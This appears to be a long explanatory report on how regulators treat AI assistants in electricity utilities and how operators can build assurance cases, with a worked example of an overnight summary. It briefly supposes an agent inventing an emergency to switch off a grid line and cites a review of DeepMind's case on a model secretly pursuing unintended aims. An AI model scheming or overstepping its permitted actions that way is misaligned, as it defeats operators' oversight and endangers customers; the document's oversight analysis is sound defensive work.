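Rare actions are much harder to test this way. A supplier that disconnects ten homes a day would need 300 working days to collect 3,000 trials and about 12 years to collect 30,000, and the model would change many times before then. Simulation can produce trials sooner, but they only test for mistakes that the simulation can represent. The supplier would do better to keep a person deciding on disconnections and a fixed limit on the number of homes than to wait for test results that could justify removing those safeguards.

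## What do regulators and official guidance ask for today?

There is no official pass mark against which a utility can compare its assistant's test results. Most of what governments have published about AI in utilities is advice that operators don't have to follow. The rules that do bind them mostly predate language models and cover areas such as disconnections, customer data and access to control rooms. These rules apply whether an employee or an assistant does the work.

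### The joint guidance on control systems

Nine agencies from seven countries published the most detailed advice in December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the national cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, led the group. The others were the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and changes no existing legal duty. It has four principles:

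1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how it can fail in their own plant, check that its developers worked securely, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether to use it in OT at all. An established tool may already do the job.
3. Set up governance and assurance. Operators should decide who is responsible for the system, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. People remain responsible for safety, and the plant must keep running if the AI fails.

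The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can hallucinate. By safety they mean physical safety, so the warning would cover a decision to open a circuit breaker but not a wrong bill.

It is less clear whether the warning covers advice. An assistant that wrongly tells an operator that a line is in service makes no decision, but the operator may well act on the statement. The agencies cite false information reaching operators as a reason for the warning, so a cautious control room would apply it to advice on safety too.

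The guidance recommends pushing data one way, out of the control network, which suits most read-only assistants. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

Much of the guidance concerns suppliers. A contract should require the vendor to say which AI features a product contains, where the model runs and what software it depends on. The operator should be able to switch those features off and decide whether the vendor may train models on the operator's data. The vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This duty to notify could be the most valuable term for a meter assistant, since a fault that one utility discovers probably affects every other utility with the same product.

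Operators should also set thresholds at which they go back to conventional automation or manual work. For example, a control room might stop using alarm summaries if more than 1% of the summaries it samples are wrong, but it would have to choose that figure itself. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs with the time of each, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The agencies tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real problems. This recommendation gets only one sentence in the guidance but deserves more attention. Suppose an assistant reviews 1,000 outage requests, ten of which contain a real fault. It flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 flags (15%) are right, although the vendor could truthfully advertise that it finds 90% of faults.

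The agencies are less exact about what would be acceptable. They give a hypothetical example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but they require only that false alarms be rare.

The agencies also admit that current international standards for AI are broadly aimed at office IT. AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and auditors may struggle to trace an AI system's decisions. The three technical documents that the agencies recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, concern security, so an operator could follow them and still not know how often its assistant misreads a sensor.

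The guidance clearly covers a control-room assistant but mostly doesn't cover a billing assistant that reads a copy of the meter data. Metering software that can disconnect homes is harder to classify. The agencies define operational technology (OT) to include systems that manage devices interacting with the physical world, so an assistant that can send disconnection commands is connected to OT wherever its server is located.

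### NIST's planned profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in any industry and writes "profiles" that apply it to particular fields. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, announced that NIST was starting a profile for critical infrastructure. The note contains no requirements and gives no date for a draft.

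The planned profile will cover both office systems and OT, so it should apply to meter assistants as well as control-room ones. Sheh and Stanley want it to address the need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. Language models don't normally behave this way, but ordinary software around them can. One of the note's examples is a "deterministic diagnostic assistant" that gives auditable reasons for its recommendations.

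Another example is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own, within tested limits. NIST therefore seems more willing than the nine agencies to consider AI that acts on its own. The two positions can coexist, since blocking a suspicious login is very different from opening a breaker. But if such an agent disconnected the wrong computer in a control centre, operators could be unable to monitor part of the grid.

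### State regulators

New York's Public Service Commission requires the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings were due in 60 days, which was 16 November if counted from the vote on 17 September. Utilities must explain how they use AI and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, the category that includes language models. National Grid, one of the companies affected, said it would provide the required inventory.

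Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted governance frameworks, Utility Dive reports. The commission defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This covers load-forecasting software and a chatbot that recommends a tariff. It probably also covers an assistant that only repeats stored readings, because the order requires companies to identify their generative models, though a company might argue that such an assistant makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions.

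The order requires disclosure but doesn't limit what an assistant may do. A utility that let an assistant disconnect customers could comply by reporting it, though the state's separate rules on disconnection would still apply. Reports every six months will also miss much, because the model behind an assistant may change several times between them. Still, the inventories could give the commission a list of which utilities use language models and for what, which no regulator seems to have had.

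Arizona's regulator has so far only asked for information from electricity and gas companies and the larger water companies. It opened its inquiry in March 2026 and planned a workshop before the end of the year (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). The announcement mentions forecasting, storm response and buying equipment as examples, but not customer service or metering.

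### The North American grid

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and regulators can fine companies that break them. One group of these, the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, covers the security of control centres, large power stations and major lines, but not household meters or most local lines.

The CIP standards do not mention AI. NERC published a white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but such papers are not binding. This one also predates CAISO's outage pilot and most of the agents that utilities are now testing.

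Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance with NERC's standards, rates AI as a moderate risk to its region, according to its March slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026). The rating combines errors and cyberattacks with the growth in electricity demand from data centres, so operators can learn little from it about assistants. Dziho calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators, and recommends human review, role-based access, and fitting AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks.

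None of Dziho's worked examples uses a language model. In one, a small statistical model predicted which points on a test network would have voltage problems. It was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points that did have problems. Dziho presents it as a teaching example, and it shows why an operator should ask for more than an accuracy figure.

### Could an AI agent hold access to grid systems?

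The CIP standard on personnel, CIP-004, is based on the assumption that whoever logs in is a person. Before employees or contractors get electronic access to the more important grid systems, the company must confirm their identity, check their criminal record and train them. It must also withdraw their access promptly when they leave. Other CIP standards cover software and require the company to record what it has installed and to control changes.

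An AI agent fits neither set of rules well. It has no criminal record to check, and if an outside company hosts the model, the agent's behaviour can change without the utility installing anything.

According to blogger Tom Alrich's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, 2026), several well-known figures in grid security had accepted that the CIP standards should be expanded to allow AI and were debating how to do it. They suggested something like treating an agent as a person who had passed the background check and the training, and giving it full electronic access. Alrich names none of them and strongly opposes the idea, so his account may make it look weaker than it did in the discussion.

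Alrich's own argument starts from how people come to accept a risky technology such as email. They can assess the risk before they use it, and they trust the supplier to fix serious faults, or at least to warn them. A language model fails on both counts, in Alrich's view:

- Nobody can read the inside of a model and work out what it will do in every situation. If an agent can switch off a line in an emergency, nobody can be certain that it will never invent an emergency.
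- If the agent does misbehave, the supplier can't find the cause and remove it. The supplier can only add a control against that particular behaviour, and the fault may come back in a slightly different form.

Alrich contrasts language models with older "expert systems", whose if-then rules a person could read. Alrich concludes that a language model can "never be definitively audited", so an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

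Alrich's premise about auditing is largely right. Testing can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate but can't bring it to zero, and suppliers sometimes find that a corrected fault returns under different wording. That alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Alrich writes that the grid needs 100% certainty, but no human operator or conventional program provides that either, as FirstEnergy's alarm failure showed.

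The argument also leaves out the software around the model, which engineers can audit. If that software accepts only three kinds of command and a person approves each one, the utility can be confident about which commands might reach the grid without knowing what the model will propose. This is a reason to consider giving an agent narrow permissions, but it doesn't support giving it full access on the same terms as a trained operator.

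A better argument for changing the rules than the one Alrich reports is that, if the standards ignore agents, a company may be tempted to run one under an employee's login. The records would then show a person doing what the agent did. The standards could put agents in a separate category, without treating them as people, and require each one to have its own identity, a short list of permitted commands and a means of immediate shutdown. In place of a background check, they could require the company to keep test results for the exact version in use.

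Alrich has no objection to assistants that advise. The argument is that the CIP requirements cover systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they don't apply to a model whose advice is taken by an authorised person. This may not always hold, because an operator in an emergency can act on a suggestion in two minutes. NERC's guidance on identifying covered systems has also long included those that give operators their awareness of the grid, so an assistant that operators relied on for that purpose might fall under the standards. If the assistant read protected material such as security settings or detailed network diagrams, the CIP rules on information would also matter.

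Alrich adds that only very naive staff would follow an AI system blindly, but the skin doctors' results suggest that specialists can be misled too.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the systems suitably accurate. Utilities using them will have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

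These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as explained in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three conditions that must all hold for a utility:

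1. The supplier intends the system as a safety component.
2. Its use concerns the management and operation of the supply.
3. The national government has designated the utility a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure, so software that only informs, organises or optimises doesn't qualify. Software does qualify if, for instance, it detects a situation that may lead directly to physical harm or supervises another safety system.

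The table gives some of the examples for utilities in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| Supply | AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Electricity | Warns the control centre of likely outages | No |
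| Electricity | Acts as an assistant that recommends actions and predicts consumption | No |
| Electricity | Checks photographs of newly installed meters | No |
| Water | Serves as a pressure sensor in a monitoring system | Yes |
| Water | Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Gas | Predicts pipeline maintenance, with separate safety systems in place | No |
| Heating | Guides robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems | No |

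A clerk's meter assistant is almost certainly not high-risk under these examples. A control-room assistant is much harder to classify because the first two rows describe nearly the same thing. An assistant that summarises alarms for an operator deciding whether to shut down a line both supports a decision on a critical function and presents anomalies for a person to check, so a supplier could argue for either classification.

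The Commission observes that a false outage warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning is also incomplete, because a missed warning could be more serious if operators had come to rely on the system and stopped checking other sources.

The examples don't mention software that disconnects customers. Such software has no protective function, which suggests that it isn't a safety component, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. A wrong disconnection could kill someone who depends on a ventilator. A utility planning to let an assistant disconnect customers in the EU would need legal advice, and even the final guidelines might not settle the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice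 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act also lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so an assistant that scored customers before offering them a payment plan might be covered, even though one that only explained their bills would not be.

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, though systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside an assistant counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a utility could install an assistant in November 2027 and update its model for years without having to meet those duties.

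Since 2 August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure that people using ordinary chatbots know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty covers an assistant that answers customers' questions about bills, but it does not require suppliers to tell customers how often the answers are wrong.

### Great Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills so that AI is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It covers both suppliers and network companies, so it applies to assistants used in metering and in control rooms, but it adds no duties beyond those in companies' licences.

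Those licences already restrict what an assistant could lawfully do. A supplier may not disconnect a pensioner who lives alone between October and March for an unpaid bill. Before moving a customer in debt to prepayment against their will, it must make a welfare visit and at least ten attempts to contact them, and it may not switch some vulnerable households at all. If an assistant told to clear overdue accounts switched every customer who hadn't replied, the supplier would almost certainly break its licence and could not defend itself by blaming the software.

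The Smart Energy Code is also binding, but its checks on metering commands mainly establish which company sent them. The licence rules protect customers better against a mistaken assistant because they concern what happens to the household. However, they usually take effect only after the harm, when Ofgem investigates or a customer complains.

### What the instruments share, and what they leave out

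| Instrument | Does it bind utilities? | Meter or billing assistant | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance | No | Mainly if it can send commands | Yes |
| NIST profile (planned) | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York order | Yes, to report | Yes | Yes |
| Arizona inquiry | No | Yes | Yes |
| NERC's CIP standards | Yes | Generally not | Depends on its access and on how operators use it |
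| EU high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Rarely | Depends on its function and on the utility |
| Ofgem guidance | No | Yes | Yes |
| British supply licences | Yes | Through the results of its actions | No |

The documents written about AI agree that a utility should know which AI systems it has, make somebody responsible for each one and keep people in charge of important decisions. They differ mostly in whether these steps are mandatory.

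Regulators and official guidance rely heavily on human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. Neither the Act nor the guidance requires a utility to plant errors and measure how many its staff catch.

No instrument in the table sets an acceptable error rate for an assistant's answers or a minimum number of trials. A wrong daily average and a wrong line status need very different limits, so a single figure for both would be useless. But engineers who build a protective shutdown system can look up the failure rate for each safety integrity level, while a utility buying an assistant has to set its own target or accept the vendor's.

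Shared-evidence failures, in which an assistant and the check on it rely on the same wrong data, get little attention. The nine agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as a separate voltage reading. This is sound advice and close to what Xia tested, but the agencies don't extend it to automatic safety gates. A utility could follow every document in the table and still have an assistant and a digital twin that use the same wrong line limit.

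Few of the rules would reveal an assistant's mistakes. From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU must report serious incidents, including severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Giving 500 households the wrong total would not count as such a disruption. Published accounts of the New York order mention inventories and policies but no counts of errors. Another utility with the same product might learn of the fault only when its own customers complained.

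## What should an operator have to show before relying on one?

No regulator sets an error limit for these assistants, so a utility that wants to rely on one has to choose its own limit and justify it. Engineers in other hazardous industries provide this kind of justification in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. They usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it.

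### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "this assistant is accurate enough for billing clerks". Its writers break that claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the other parts. An argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims establish the claim above them, and a side claim is an assumption the argument needs. A defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

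Suppose a utility claims that its assistant reports daily totals correctly, and its evidence is a test with 3,000 correct answers. A reviewer points out that the test left out the two days a year when the clocks change. The utility can defeat this doubt by testing the assistant on old records from those days, or mitigate it by having staff calculate those totals themselves. Otherwise it must record a residual doubt and decide whether to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes these options and notes that the method doesn't set how much evidence is enough, probably because that depends on the use.

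People who write an assurance case tend to notice the evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which set out this version of the method, therefore asks them to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) and record each one.

### What functional-safety engineers have written about AI

A utility has no finished standard for AI in safety equipment to certify an assistant against yet. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin still found none in October 2026, in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. The main international document on the subject is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are writing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.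 The requirements will supplement existing functional-safety standards, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

TR 5469, published in an identical Indian edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), classifies an AI system by its use and its technology. Usage Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and Level B covers AI that engineers use to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

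The technology classes run from I, where existing safety standards are enough, to III, where they are not enough even with additional methods. In 2024, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate method for Class III at Levels A to C. At Level D, engineers can use existing ways of reducing risk for any class. ISO and IEC expect deep learning models to fall in Class II or III, so a large language model is probably Class III. A utility would then have to show that its assistant belongs at Level D.

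That is harder than it looks, even for a read-only assistant. A one-way copy of the data keeps the assistant away from the protection equipment, but staff read its summaries and then operate the grid. ISO and IEC's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An assistant would fit that example if its mistakes led staff to overload transformers.

Flehmig and colleagues' own design shows that the boundary between Levels C and D is arguable. Their AI system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional controller shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They put the forecasting system at Level D because a fault in it can't stop the shutdown. But its purpose is to make shutdowns rarer, which sounds like the Level C example. The two systems can also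 use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

A utility would do well to argue separately that the protection works whatever the assistant writes and that the assistant won't cause the protection to act more often. It can show the first with a wiring diagram, but it needs the rest of the assurance case to show the second.

### A case for an overnight summary

A hypothetical network company has 40 substations and 200,000 smart meters. At 06:00 each day, a read-only assistant writes a one-page summary of the night's data. At 07:00, the shift engineer decides where to send repair crews and whether planned maintenance can go ahead.

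One night at 02:10, the temperature sensor on transformer 2 at one of the substations stops reporting, and the database keeps its last value, 61°C. A cooling fan on the transformer then fails, and the transformer warms to 88°C. The summary describes transformer 2 as normal, with a highest temperature of 61°C, so the engineer releases transformer 1 for maintenance. Transformer 2 now carries the whole load and overheats. Its protection works as intended and switches it off, which may prevent a fire, but 9,000 homes lose power.

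The company's top claim is that no operating decision will rest on an uncorrected wrong summary. It needs to define its terms before anyone can test that claim. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case never defined severe harm, so *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had to supply a definition.

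Here, an operating decision could mean sending a crew, releasing equipment for work or switching part of the network. A summary is wrong if a false statement or an omission in it would change such a decision. "No decision" also has to become a rate, because no test can show that something will never happen. The company might accept one such decision in ten years. With one summary a day,

*bad decisions a year* = 365 × *w* × *m*

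where *w* is the share of summaries that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong ones that staff miss. The target is 0.1 a year. If staff miss one wrong summary in ten, the assistant can write one a year. If they miss 35%, roughly as the skin doctors did, it can write only one every three and a half years. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,100 nights without an error to support the first figure and about 3,800 to support the second, which is more than ten years of records.

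Five sub-claims support the top claim. The first three, on data selection, figures and gaps, keep *w* low. The fourth, on staff checking, keeps *m* low. The fifth, on fallback, lets the company stop using the assistant if any of the others fails.

**Data selection.** The operator should have to show that the summary covers the right equipment, the right hours and every item the control room has agreed it must mention. The job is the same each night, so programmers can write the queries once and engineers can review them, rather than the model writing new ones. The evidence is that review, plus a test on data from past nights for which staff know what happened. The list of items is the weakest part, because staff will base it on past trouble and the next fault may be of a kind they haven't seen.

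**Figures.** This sub-claim is that every number comes from a tool and carries its unit and time. It is the easiest to support, because ordinary software can insert the numbers and engineers can inspect its code. Words such as "normal" are the weak point, because they contain no number to check. The company could allow "normal" only when a fixed rule is met, for instance that the temperature stayed below 75°C and at least 95% of the readings arrived.

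An operator should show that the summary reports any data that are missing, estimated or old. Testers can freeze a sensor or delete readings in a copy of the database and check whether the warning appears. A rule that flags any temperature unchanged for an hour would have caught the failed sensor by 03:10. But if the company has 400 such sensors and the temperature at 1% of them really does stay steady for an hour each night, the summary will contain about four false warnings every morning, and staff may learn to ignore them. The evidence is weakest for a sensor that drifts slowly, because its readings keep arriving and look plausible. A separate measurement could expose the drift, though such checks also have limits.

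**Staff checking.** Before each decision, the engineer compares the relevant part of the summary with the source data. The company can test this by planting errors. If staff catch about 30 without missing any, that would support the assumption that they miss no more than one in ten. This is probably the weakest of the five sub-claims. People check more carefully when they suspect an exercise, and in 2003 nobody at FirstEnergy appears to have noticed the flat lines on the control-room charts. The company can at least keep the task small. If three transformers are due for maintenance, the engineer needs to open three charts, which might take six minutes.

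The **fallback** sub-claim is that staff can make the morning's decisions without the summary, and the evidence for it is a timed drill. If reading the old screens takes 90 minutes and staff start at 06:00, they won't finish by 07:00, so the company must find a second person or start maintenance later. This sub-claim can also become false without anyone changing the assistant. If the company moves the night analyst to another job because the summaries are good, the fallback no longer exists, although the document still describes it.

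The company then records the doubts that remain. An early version of the list might look like this.

| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits an item on the agreed list | Software withholds any summary with an item missing | Defeated, if the test of this software succeeds |
| A sensor drifts slowly | Compare it with the sensor on the neighbouring transformer | Mitigated |
| The engineer doesn't open the chart | The release form asks for a reading that appears only on the chart | Mitigated |
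| The database assigns a sensor to the wrong transformer | Crews check labels at each maintenance visit | Residual until every site has had a visit |
| A fault occurs that nobody thought to list | Staff review the list after each incident | Residual |
| The replayed winters were all mild | Add simulated storm nights | Residual, because the simulation may be unrealistic |

Another doubt is that the replay of old nights supports the sub-claims on both data selection and figures, so if staff have misrecorded what happened on those nights, both sub-claims lose support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case with the same weakness, and lists as an open doubt, rated high, that two of the case's claims rest on one method of evaluation.

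### If the assistant proposes an action

Suppose the same assistant may also suggest moving 4 megawatts of load from transformer 2 to a neighbouring substation. The existing sub-claims still have to hold, since a temperature reading that has stopped updating would undermine a proposal as much as a summary. The company must also show that the engineer sees exactly which equipment is involved and the predicted effect, that software can carry out only the action the engineer approved, and that some of the evidence behind the approval comes from a source other than the data the assistant used.

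*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it. These measurements can inform a functional-safety analysis, though the framework isn't a safety standard. Interruption needs particular care on a grid. If moving the load takes two switching steps, the company has to show that the network is safe when somebody stops the sequence after the first.

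Planted errors can also test whether engineers catch bad proposals. If they approve a proposal to move load onto a substation that is already full, the approval step is not an effective safeguard, however well the software enforces it.

### Why the case for acting alone is hardest

An assistant that acts alone has no engineer to catch its mistakes. In the formula, *m* becomes 1, so the same target of one bad decision in ten years allows only one wrong judgement in 3,650 nights. To support that figure, the company would need about 11,000 nights, or 30 years, without an error. A safety gate could replace the engineer, but the company would need to show how often the gate misses an error and whether it fails on the same cases as the assistant.

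Speed makes this harder. The August 2026 safety case lists as unresolved the possibility that an AI system acts faster than its overseers can respond. Ordinary software has already caused such harm, and the review of DeepMind's case cites two examples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, one accepted change reached a system with wide privileges, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

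If a language model is in technology Class III of TR 5469 and its actions affect a safety function, ISO and IEC offer no method that the company could cite.

The case for letting an assistant act alone is most plausible when fixed limits keep even its worst mistake small. ISO and IEC suggest confining an AI component to a safe set of actions and having a conventional backup take over when software detects unsafe conditions. For example, an operator might let the assistant request new readings from at most 50 smart meters per hour. As long as the code enforces that limit, the worst the model can do is waste some network traffic. The same argument would not justify letting the assistant disconnect customers, because even one wrong disconnection could endanger somebody.

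The table sets out what a network company might reasonably require at each authority level. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Authority level | Evidence before launch | Who approves its use | Monitoring | When to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Replay of old nights, planted gaps and errors, a timed drill | Control-room manager | Weekly sample checked against the source data | A wrong summary affects a decision, or staff correct three in a quarter |
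| Proposing | All of the above, simulated actions, planted bad proposals and an independent measurement | The manager and a safety engineer from outside the project | All rejected proposals and a sample of accepted ones | An action differs from the one approved, or staff miss more than one planted proposal in ten |
| Acting | All of the above that still applies, and proof that fixed limits make the worst mistake tolerable | A senior executive, after outside review, for each type of action | A live count of actions, watched by someone who can stop them | Any action breaks a limit, nobody can explain an action, or the monitoring fails |

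### Records and retesting

A safety case should cover a system from early development until its owner retires it, as Feakins and colleagues stress. They criticise many AI safety cases for concentrating on release, when testers have looked for problems and found none. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which tests before release are only one part of the safety argument.

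After the 9,000 homes lose power, an investigator will want to know why the engineer released transformer 1. The expert Wilden quoted in Utility Dive in October 2026 said that most utilities could not find out what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey finding, but it is plausible because utilities designed their logs for people and conventional software.

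If the failed sensor recovers at 10:00 and uploads its stored readings, the database will show 88°C at 05:30, and an investigator who looks only there will conclude that the assistant misread the data. The company therefore has to keep the readings as they stood at 06:00. It also needs the queries, the exact text on the screen, any warnings, the versions of the model and its instructions, and a record of which charts the engineer opened.

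Running the assistant again is a poor substitute for these records. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because models can vary from run to run and because their behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies.

The readings are unlikely to be hard to store. Twelve half-hourly readings from each of 200,000 meters come to 2.4 million a night. At 50 bytes each, that is 120 megabytes a night, or about 44 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a bigger concern, so the company should keep only totals where they are enough and set deletion dates for any individual readings it keeps.

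Even complete records won't fully answer the expert's "why". They show which data the model received and what it wrote, but nobody can yet read the full cause of a sentence from a model's internal numbers. If an investigator asks the model to explain itself, it only generates more text. In the transformer case, though, knowing what the model received and wrote would be enough to find the frozen sensor.

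The company can test its records by asking someone outside the project to reconstruct a summary from three months earlier. If that takes more than a day or two, the records are probably incomplete.

ISO and IEC warn that when a model keeps changing, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The company should keep the old version in use until the new one has passed the same replay and planted-fault tests. It should also retest after changes to the instructions, the database or the network. The case also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year away. Reviewers of DeepMind's case found no clear period of validity in it, and recommended specifying what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

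### Reports, drills and responsibility

Staff should report the errors they correct as well as those that cause harm. If they catch 90% of wrong summaries and report nine in a year, the assistant probably wrote about ten, and one may have affected a decision unnoticed. The company had planned for one wrong summary a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce three in a quarter only about once in 460 quarters, so three corrections in a quarter are a good reason to stop and investigate. A year without reports could mean that the assistant made no errors or that staff stopped checking, and the weekly sample helps to show which.

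Drills without the assistant show whether the fallback still works. One morning a month might be enough if every shift takes part, including people who joined after the assistant was introduced and never learned the old routine. The company should record how long decisions took and whether the drill exposed problems that the assistant's recent summaries had missed.

Supplier contracts determine whether much of this is possible. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis of EU law, that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. If a supplier hosts the model and deletes its logs after 30 days, a utility that discovers a billing error after three months will have lost part of the record. The contract should give the utility its own copy of the logs and notice of model changes and faults found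 by other customers.

A named person also has to be responsible. Santee Cooper's finance chief told reporters that the company wants to automate routine work while keeping human operators accountable, according to Utility Dive. That is sensible, but "human operators" could mean anyone on the shift. The overnight summary needs one owner who can switch it off without asking permission, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner should not be someone whose bonus depends on how many staff use the assistant.

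### Could the case become paperwork?

A company can write an assurance case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety". A utility may have signed the contract, announced the savings and reassigned the night analyst before the writing starts. The writer, who probably works on the project, then has a strong incentive to find the evidence sufficient. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that cases become "self-righteous" when developers assess themselves or no regulation applies, and both conditions hold for many utility assistants.

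According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Greenblatt argues that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The overnight summary gives their reply some support, because without the sub-claim on fallback, the company might have run thousands of tests on the assistant and never timed its staff on the old screens.

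Independent review is a partial remedy. Six people reviewed DeepMind's case for about a day a week over three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether it covered only the model or also its tools and safeguards. They also disputed its central assumption, that severe harm would require an AI system as stealthy as the most skilled humans, citing the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures as counter-examples. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could review the case mainly because the company had published its argument.

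Many read-only assistants do not justify four months of work. An engineer from another utility's control room could probably find the worst faults in the overnight case within a week by challenging each sub-claim in turn. The reviewer should not depend on the supplier for work, and ideally not on the utility either, though a small company may struggle to find anyone who qualifies.

Conditions for withdrawing an assistant help if the company commits to them before it sees the results. A countable limit, such as three corrected summaries in a quarter, is better than "if performance is unsatisfactory", which lets managers decide that it never is. Managers could still keep the count low by discouraging reports, which is a good reason to have someone outside the control room check the weekly sample. They may also hesitate to switch off an assistant if nobody can do the work without it, so the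 drills matter here too.

An operator should have to show more when a mistake could do more harm. For an assistant that only helps staff find passages in office manuals, two pages stating its purpose, its owner, its known gaps and how to switch it off would probably be enough.
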